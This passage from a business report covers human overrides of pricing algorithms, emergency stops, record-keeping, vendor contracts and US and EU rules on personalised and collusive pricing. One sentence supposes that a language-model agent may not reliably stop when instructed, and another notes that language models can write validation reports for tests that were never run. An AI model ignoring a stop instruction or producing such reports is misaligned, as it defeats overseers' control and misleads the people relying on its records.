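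A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 47 percent chose to use the model. The share was 71 percent among those who could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68 percent among those limited to 2. People seemed to want some control but to care little about how much. Those limited to 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

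Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model and it forecast better than they did. A firm can copy this by letting managers change any price by a few percent without asking for approval. But if the system sets prices worse than the managers do, making them more willing to use it will reduce profit.

Choosing to use a system is also different from following it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, paid 300 people to run firms in laboratory markets. Each market had two firms selling the same product at a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers who bought from the cheaper firm if it charged no more than 4. A third of the participants set all prices themselves. Another third could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole game. The rest could receive the algorithm's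 recommendations and override them.

The algorithm had learned to collude in simulations. It charged 4, the price that gave the two firms the highest combined profit, until either firm charged something else. It then charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and returned to 4.

Between 45 and 86 percent of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the game and the arrangement. On average, 53 percent did so when they had to give up control and 82 percent when they could override it. Adoption fell over the five games in both groups. If everyone had adopted the algorithm and followed it, prices would have stayed at 4. Instead, by the last game, they were highest among people who had no algorithm:

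| Average market price | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Algorithm without override | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Algorithm with override | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Without override, many markets had one participant who used the algorithm and one who did not. In about a third of those markets, the participant without the algorithm repeatedly undercut it and then charged 1 to make it return to 4. This earned 210 points over two rounds, less than the 240 from charging 4 every time, but it left the algorithm's user with only 30. The researchers conclude that these participants cared more about beating their opponent than about earning money.

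People who could override the algorithm accepted it in principle but rejected its advice when following it looked costly. When it recommended a price of 1, they charged more in 32 to 43 percent of cases, which delayed its return to 4. They also often charged less than 4 when it recommended 4. As a result, when both members of a pair had adopted the algorithm, they earned about 69 points each per round with override, compared with 120 without it.

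Customers benefited from these overrides, and the algorithm's advice was profitable only because it kept prices at the monopoly level. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much profit a firm loses by overriding software that prices competitively. But it does show that a high adoption rate does not prove that managers follow the system or that letting them override it improves results.

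### A procedure for testing overrides

Zalando's experiments suggest a routine that other firms can use permanently. The firm starts by recording each override, with the system's price, the manager's price, the forecasts for both and a reason, which the manager writes before the result is known. It should also record changes to the system's settings, since a manager can use those to override thousands of prices at once.

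The firm then scores each override by taking the predicted profit at the manager's price and subtracting the predicted profit at the system's price. In the example of the €100 shoes, the system predicted a profit of €720 at 20 percent off and €500 at 40 percent off, so a manager who chooses 40 percent gets a score of −€220. Most scores will be negative because the system normally picks the price with the highest predicted profit. A positive score usually means that a guardrail or a revenue target kept it from doing so.

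The score ranks overrides, but it cannot show on its own that the manager is wrong, since she may know that the forecast is wrong. The firm needs an experiment to find out whether the ranking separates good overrides from bad ones. It can block a random 20 percent of overrides, keep the system's price for those products, and compare the results with those of the overrides it allowed. It should follow each product until the stock is gone or the season ends, so that the comparison includes unsold stock. The firm should never block corrections of obvious errors, such as a price below cost caused by a wrong stock count.

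Zalando's managers did not know about the blocking, so they could not change their behaviour in response. A permanent programme would be hard to keep secret, and managers who discovered it would have reason to resent it. It is better to tell them that the firm blocks a fifth of overrides at random, and to watch whether they start proposing more or larger ones.

After one season, the results might look like this. The figures are invented, and assume that profit per product has a standard deviation of €100:

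| Reason for override | Allowed | Blocked | Profit gained by allowing, per override | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local event or rival's closure | 400 | 100 | €30 | €8 to €52 |
| Too much stock | 400 | 100 | −€25 | −€47 to −€3 |
| Price looks wrong | 400 | 100 | €5 | −€17 to €27 |

Here the firm would let managers act freely on local knowledge. It would require a second person's approval for overrides about stock, which the system already takes into account, and keep testing the third group. Blocking the 100 local overrides cost the firm about €3,000 in lost earnings. It can block fewer once it is confident that they help.

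The firm should apply this to types of override rather than to individuals. For one manager with 50 overrides, 10 of them blocked, the plausible range would extend about €69 either side of the estimate, too wide to judge her by. The firm can also group overrides by product age, given the car-parts result, and by score. If overrides with the lowest scores lose money season after season, the system can block them automatically and let the manager appeal. Even then, the experiments by Dietvorst and his co-authors are a reason to leave every manager room for small adjustments.

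### Who may stop the system

An override replaces one price, but a fault like the one at RepricerExpress can affect thousands at once. That fault lasted an hour on a Friday evening, so a rule that only the commercial director may stop the system would probably have been useless. The person on duty needs the authority to stop the system without asking permission, and should not be blamed if the alarm turns out to be false.

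False alarms usually cost little. In the earlier example of a retailer with 1,000 stores, the system adds €200 per store per week, or about €1,200 an hour across the firm, so an unnecessary three-hour stop costs around €3,600. A one-hour fault at the much smaller video games retailer caused it to ship goods worth more than three times that amount.

The firm should write down when staff should stop the system. Good reasons include many prices below cost, a missing or corrupted data feed, and prices that have got past a guardrail. The shop's own software can stop the system automatically in these cases, which helps at night. A single surprising price calls for an override rather than a shutdown. Ordinary variation in sales could explain a disappointing month, so the firm should respond to one with a review.

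Staff also need to know which prices apply after a stop. Freezing the current ones would have kept the stock on sale for a penny. The firm should store the last price list that passed its checks and go back to it after a stop, and should hold any suspicious orders that have not yet shipped. If an outside vendor runs the software, the firm needs a way to cut off the software's access to the shop without the vendor's help. The firm also needs to be able to withdraw a language-model agent's permission to change prices, because this is more reliable than instructing the agent to stop.

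Restarting should be harder than stopping. A named manager should approve it only after somebody has found the cause and tested the corrected system on a copy of the shop's data. She can then switch it back on for one category before the rest. Staff should rehearse the whole sequence at least once a year, preferably on a quiet day, to find out how long it takes and whether the stored price list still works.

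## Assigning responsibility within the firm, to vendors and under the law

The person on duty can stop a faulty pricing system, but somebody else has to find the cause, approve the restart and answer to the board. If one team sets list prices, another sends coupons and a vendor supplies the software for both, nobody may be responsible for the price a customer pays.

### What the firm should have on file

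Each system needs one named owner who can change its settings, stop it and explain what it is for. A committee is a poor owner, because each member can assume that another is watching. The owner keeps the system's entry in an inventory, a list of everything the firm uses to set prices and offers. For a system that marks down shoes, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of footwear pricing |
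| Objective | Weekly profit after returns and delivery, plus €3 per unit for repeat purchases |
| Data | Sales, stock, costs and rivals' public prices; no data about individual customers |
| Guardrails | No price below cost; no change above 10 percent a week |
| Last test | January to March: gain of €120 to €280 per store per week |
| Last change | 4 May: vendor replaced the demand forecaster |
| Independent reviewer | Analyst in the finance department |
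| May stop the system | Anyone on duty in pricing or IT |

In this invented entry, the vendor replaced the forecaster after the test, so nobody knows whether the new version earns as much as the old one.

The firm should also store the inputs, settings and software version behind every price, because without them it cannot explain a past price once the system has changed. A retailer that reprices 50,000 products every week creates 10.4 million such records in four years. At one kilobyte each, they take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Personalised prices are harder to store. A shop that shows each of a million customers 20 individual prices a week creates as many records in about four days, and those records contain personal data that the shop may not be allowed to keep indefinitely.

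The reviewer's bonus should not depend on the system's launch. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a joint document of three American bank regulators, calls a review that works "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective and enough influence to get it changed. At DeepNetwork, such a reviewer could have made the car-loan project's data scientist include the deleted applicants when he reported his model's accuracy.

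A board can act on a report like this one: "The system earned €120 to €280 more per store per week than the old method, and the vendor charges €100. The vendor has since replaced the forecaster. We propose a 13-week test with 50 stores on the old method, which will cost about €130,000 in lost profit if the gain has held. If the new version earns less than its fee, we will cancel the contract." The directors can approve the test, refuse it or ask why the contract allowed the change. They can't do much with a report that adherence was 92 percent and the forecasts were 88 percent accurate.

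### Bank guidance, NIST and ISO

Firms that want a ready-made framework usually look at three. Banks have the longest experience, because American regulators first issued general guidance on model risk in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI.

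| | Bank guidance | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | American banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | Any organisation that builds or uses AI |
| Force | Not enforceable | Voluntary | Voluntary, but auditors can certify compliance |
| Records | Inventory and documentation of models | Inventory of AI systems, with their purpose, risks and test results | Documentation of data, tools and people, and an assessment of each system's effects |
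| Independent check | Experts who can get a model changed | People who did not build the system, or outside assessors | Internal audits, management reviews and an outside audit for the certificate |
| Bought systems | The bank validates and monitors them | The organisation manages suppliers' risks and plans for their failures | The organisation divides responsibilities between itself and its suppliers |

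The bank guidance is the most useful on how to divide effort among models. It bases scrutiny on how much business a model affects and what the model is for, so a retailer following it would spend more time checking the system that prices its bestsellers than the one that prices shoelaces. The guidance also warns that a sound model can be risky if people misuse it. For example, a clearance tool that treats unsold goods as nearly worthless would cut prices too far if used in the middle of the season.

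But a retailer's inventory should cover more than the guidance's definition of a model. It should include anything that can change a price or an offer, even a spreadsheet. The guidance's definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would miss the two booksellers' rules that raised the price of a textbook to $23 million. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so it would miss a language-model agent like the one that ran Anthropic's shop.

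NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A pricing team following it would assign responsibility for the system, describe what it is for and whom it affects, test it, and decide what to do about any problems. The framework sets no pass mark, so two firms can both follow it and accept very different risks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an auditor has checked how the firm manages its AI, but not that anyone has checked whether a particular price is good.

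There is little evidence that any of the three improves decisions. The bank regulators cite fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, but no comparison between banks that followed the old guidance closely and banks that did not. NIST deferred evaluating how effective its framework is.

The closest evidence concerns ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales grew faster. However, the companies chose whether to adopt it, and some may have gained customers who require a certificate, even if the companies worked no better than before.

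### What to put in a vendor's contract

A client has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. These terms reduce opacity most directly:

| Subject | What the client should ask for |
|---|---|
| Data sources | A list of every input, including personal data that the vendor buys or infers, with proof that the vendor may use it for pricing |
| Rivals' data | A statement of whether competitors' confidential data affects the prices or trained the model, and whether the client's own data helps to price competitors' products |
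| Changes | Notice before each update, a version number and enough time to rerun the client's test cases |
| Audit | Access for an independent auditor to the objective, the settings, the test results and a working copy |
| Logs | The inputs, version and output for every price, in a format the client can read, including after the contract ends |
| Official inquiries | Answers within a fixed number of days if a regulator or court asks |

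A contract that requires "notice of changes" needs to define the term, because a vendor that retrains its model every night can't send a useful warning each time. The contract could require notice when the vendor changes the objective, adds a data source or replaces the model, and when an automatic update changes more than an agreed share of prices in a fixed set of test cases.

Vendors have good reasons for secrecy. A client that received the full method could build its own version or show the method to a cheaper supplier. A rival that learned a client's software always matches the lowest price, down to cost, could force the client to sell at cost. Vendors also have to protect other clients' data, and answering detailed questions from hundreds of clients is expensive. Some vendors cannot explain a particular price because they do not understand it themselves.

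Many of these concerns have practical solutions. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the code and report only whether it matches the description in the contract. A vendor can also let the client run test cases without showing how the software works. The bank regulators accept that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but they still call it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design and compare its output with real outcomes.

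A holdout test can show that the software earns money, but not whether it uses competitors' confidential data to do so. A vendor can answer that question without revealing its method, so a client has little reason to sign with one that refuses to answer.

### Could the firm answer under oath?

The FTC (2026) ordered nine companies on 28 October to report on how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The companies are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand such reports for a study even if it suspects nobody of breaking the law. According to Legal 500's *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized Pricing And Pay* (2026), the companies have 45 days to answer, which puts most deadlines in mid-December, and a company official must swear to each report. A company can petition to limit or quash its order.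 If a company doesn't respond, the FTC can sue, and daily penalties can build up after 30 days.

For every method that uses personal information to set or adjust a price, the FTC wants to know:

- each input, and where it came from
- the tools the company uses, including AI, and who supplied them
- every step from the inputs to the price, including what happens when data is missing
- when the company changes or overrides the result
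- how the company validated or modified the tool
- every test, study and presentation that evaluated the method
- the exact words, place and dates of everything it told customers about the method.

The questions generally go back to 1 January 2023, though those about research and testing go back to 2021. A firm that reprices every week would have to account for about 200 rounds of prices. If it kept only the current version of the software, it might have to guess how it set the earlier prices.

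The company must also tell the FTC within 14 days which questions it cannot answer and who holds the missing information. If its contract gives it no access to the vendor's logs, it must then admit that it cannot explain its own prices.

The definitions are broad. According to the National Law Review (2026), personal information covers 24 categories, including location, reactions to earlier prices, willingness to pay and anything inferred from the other categories. Pricing includes coupons, promotions and loyalty offers, so a shop with one list price for everyone may still have to explain who gets its discounts. The FTC can request documents such as staff chats and conversations with programs like ChatGPT and Claude.

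An executive at any firm can try a small version of this. She picks one discount a customer received last year and asks the system's owner the same questions. The owner marks each answer as known, held by the vendor or unknown, and she then asks whether he would swear to the ones he marked as known. The exercise takes an afternoon, and the answers held by the vendor show which contract terms to renegotiate.

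An executive can safely deny that the firm personalises prices only if somebody has checked every input to its pricing, including those in software the firm rents. Delta and JetBlue both say that they do not set individual prices from personal data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share...* (2026), and this may well be true. Instacart said that the retailers it serves set the prices on its site, but ten months earlier it had acknowledged choosing its own markup on goods from Target.

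The orders are part of a study and do not allege wrongdoing. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, such studies typically lead to investigations and lawsuits, as the FTC's 2022 inquiry into companies that manage prescription drug benefits did. Any findings will come after the December deadlines. In 2024, the FTC sent its previous orders on the subject to eight intermediaries, such as consultancies, and it now says it learned nothing from them about actual pricing decisions.

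### What the rules require an executive to know

Most of these rules do not forbid pricing software. They make it risky for an executive not to know how the software uses data:

| Rule | Status | What the executive has to know |
|---|---|---|
| FTC policy statement | Proposed in August 2026 | Whether customers expect the same price as everyone else, which personal data changes it, and whether they agreed to that use |
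| New York's disclosure law | In force since November 2025 | Which prices an algorithm sets with personal data |
| California's AB 325 | In force since January 2026 | Whether competitors use the same software, whose data it uses, and what happens to clients that reject its prices |
| RealPage settlement | Proposed in November 2025; covers RealPage | Whether the firm's own software uses competitors' confidential data in a similar way |
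| EU consumer law | In force since May 2022 | Whether automated decision-making personalised an online price |
| EU data protection law | In force since 2018 | Whether an automated decision significantly affects a person, and how that person's data led to it |
| EU competition law | In force | Whether a shared platform limits its users' prices or discounts |

In its August announcement, the FTC conceded that it cannot ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. It argues that customers who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one. Where that expectation is reasonable, the firm would have to state clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis and with what types of data. Calling a price "specially selected" would not be enough. A shop could also mislead customers about the reason for a price. *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), from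 the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance, gives the example of a discount presented as a reward for loyalty when it depends on the customer's disposable income.

Skadden's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) says that firms may face action if they have not sufficiently verified that customers consented to the use of their data for personalized pricing. A pricing manager who buys a data set therefore needs to know what the customers in it agreed to, which may be difficult if the data has passed through several brokers.

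The FTC (2026) announced that it had extended the deadline for public comments to 25 September from 18 September, the date given in Morgan Lewis' *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy on Personalized Pricing, Seeks Public Comment* (2026). The Los Angeles Times gives 21 November. The agency received more than 3,700 comments, according to the National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing* (2026). NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, saying it lacks evidence of "a widespread problem" (MediaPost's *NetChoice To FTC* (2026)). That is a fair criticism of the evidence so far, and the new study could supply some of what is missing.

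New York requires a fixed notice next to the price: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." A firm can be fined up to $1,000 per violation. Customers can't tell from the notice which data the firm used, or whether their price is higher or lower than other people's. But to place the notice correctly, the firm must trace personal data through every pricing and discount program. Other states have added their own rules, and New Jersey's lets customers sue, according to Mondaq's *All Eyes On Personalized Pricing* (2026).

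California's AB 325 addresses collusion. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law does not ban sharing such software, but it bans using it as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans coercing anyone into adopting its recommendations. The law does not define coercion, but a court might see it in Harrington and Ortner's model, where the vendor threatens to withdraw the service from clients who depart from its prices. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because the complaint no longer has to contain facts tending to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently.

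RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents. The US Justice Department sued it in August 2024, alleging that the company collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to align their rents. Under the proposed settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' confidential data when the software recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign features that held back rent reductions, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

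The software's users faced claims too. Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the United States, agreed to pay $50 million to settle a lawsuit by renters, also without admitting wrongdoing. A client can't assume that legal responsibility for a price stays with the vendor that recommended it. Given the 12-month rule, other firms can also usefully ask their own vendors how old any confidential competitor data is when the software uses it.

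### Which EU rules reach pricing systems

The EU has no single law on pricing algorithms. Its consumer law requires a firm that sells online to tell customers when it has personalised a price using automated decision-making, but not which data it used. The firm does not have to give this notice for prices that change with demand but are the same for everybody.

Data protection law requires more when an automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's highest court decided in February 2025 that she was entitled to a comprehensible explanation of how her data led to the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the outcome, known as a counterfactual explanation, might be enough, but giving her a complex formula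 would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

A price so high that it shuts somebody out of an important service might count as a significant effect, while a slightly smaller discount on boots is unlikely to. The executive therefore has to know the largest difference between customers' prices as well as the average difference.

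The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules to systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that price life and health insurance for individuals, but not those that price shoes or choose advertisements for them. The Digital Markets Act is more helpful to advertisers because it requires the largest platforms, including Google and Meta, to give them free access on request to the platforms' measuring tools and to the data they need to verify their advertising independently. Advertisers still need a holdout to measure the incremental effect.

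A Lithuanian case shows how a firm can face liability for collusion by doing nothing. More than 30 travel agencies sold trips through a shared booking system called Eturas. In August 2011 its administrator told them in a message that online discounts would be capped at 3 percent, and then built the cap into the software. The EU's highest court held in 2016 that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it, but that authorities could presume an agency had colluded if it knew of the message and did not object. An agency could rebut this by publicly distancing itself from the cap, reporting it to the authorities or showing that it had regularly given larger discounts.

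Somebody at the firm should read every notice a vendor sends about a change to shared pricing software and record the firm's response. If nobody reads the notices, a court can still infer from other evidence that the firm knew about a restriction, and executives cannot object to it in time.

### When the paperwork is wrong

Good records can make people trust a system that nobody has properly examined. In January 2012, JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new model for estimating how much its portfolio could lose in a day. Reviewers approved the model under the bank's formal review process, and the estimate fell from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion that year.

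The bank's own task force described the errors in 2013. Staff filled in the model's spreadsheets by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The reviewers had noted that the manual process was prone to error, but approved the model anyway. Traders' decisions and weak supervision also contributed to the loss, but the approval gave managers a reason to believe the lower number.

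Reviews can still be useful, since a reviewer who recalculated one result by hand might well have found the mistake in this case. But the 2026 bank guidance acknowledges that material risk can remain after rigorous validation. A board that sees the word "validated" should therefore ask what the reviewers tried, what they could not test and what they made the team change.

Language models have made the problem worse, because they can write a convincing inventory entry or validation report in a minute even if no test was run. A firm can check its records by trying to use them. Each quarter, someone outside the pricing team can pick 20 past prices at random and ask the algorithm's owner to reproduce them from the stored inputs, settings and software version. If one record in five is unusable, a sample of 20 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one unusable record. If the software is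 rented, the vendor has to reproduce the prices, which also tests whether the firm gets the access to logs that its contract promises.

The firm can test its reviewers in a similar way by occasionally giving them a practice copy of a system with a planted fault, such as a formula that leaves out returns. If they approve it, the firm should repeat its recent reviews before relying on them. It should also track how often reviews lead to changes. Twenty approvals without a correction could mean that the teams build excellent systems or that the reviewer never has time to open the spreadsheets.
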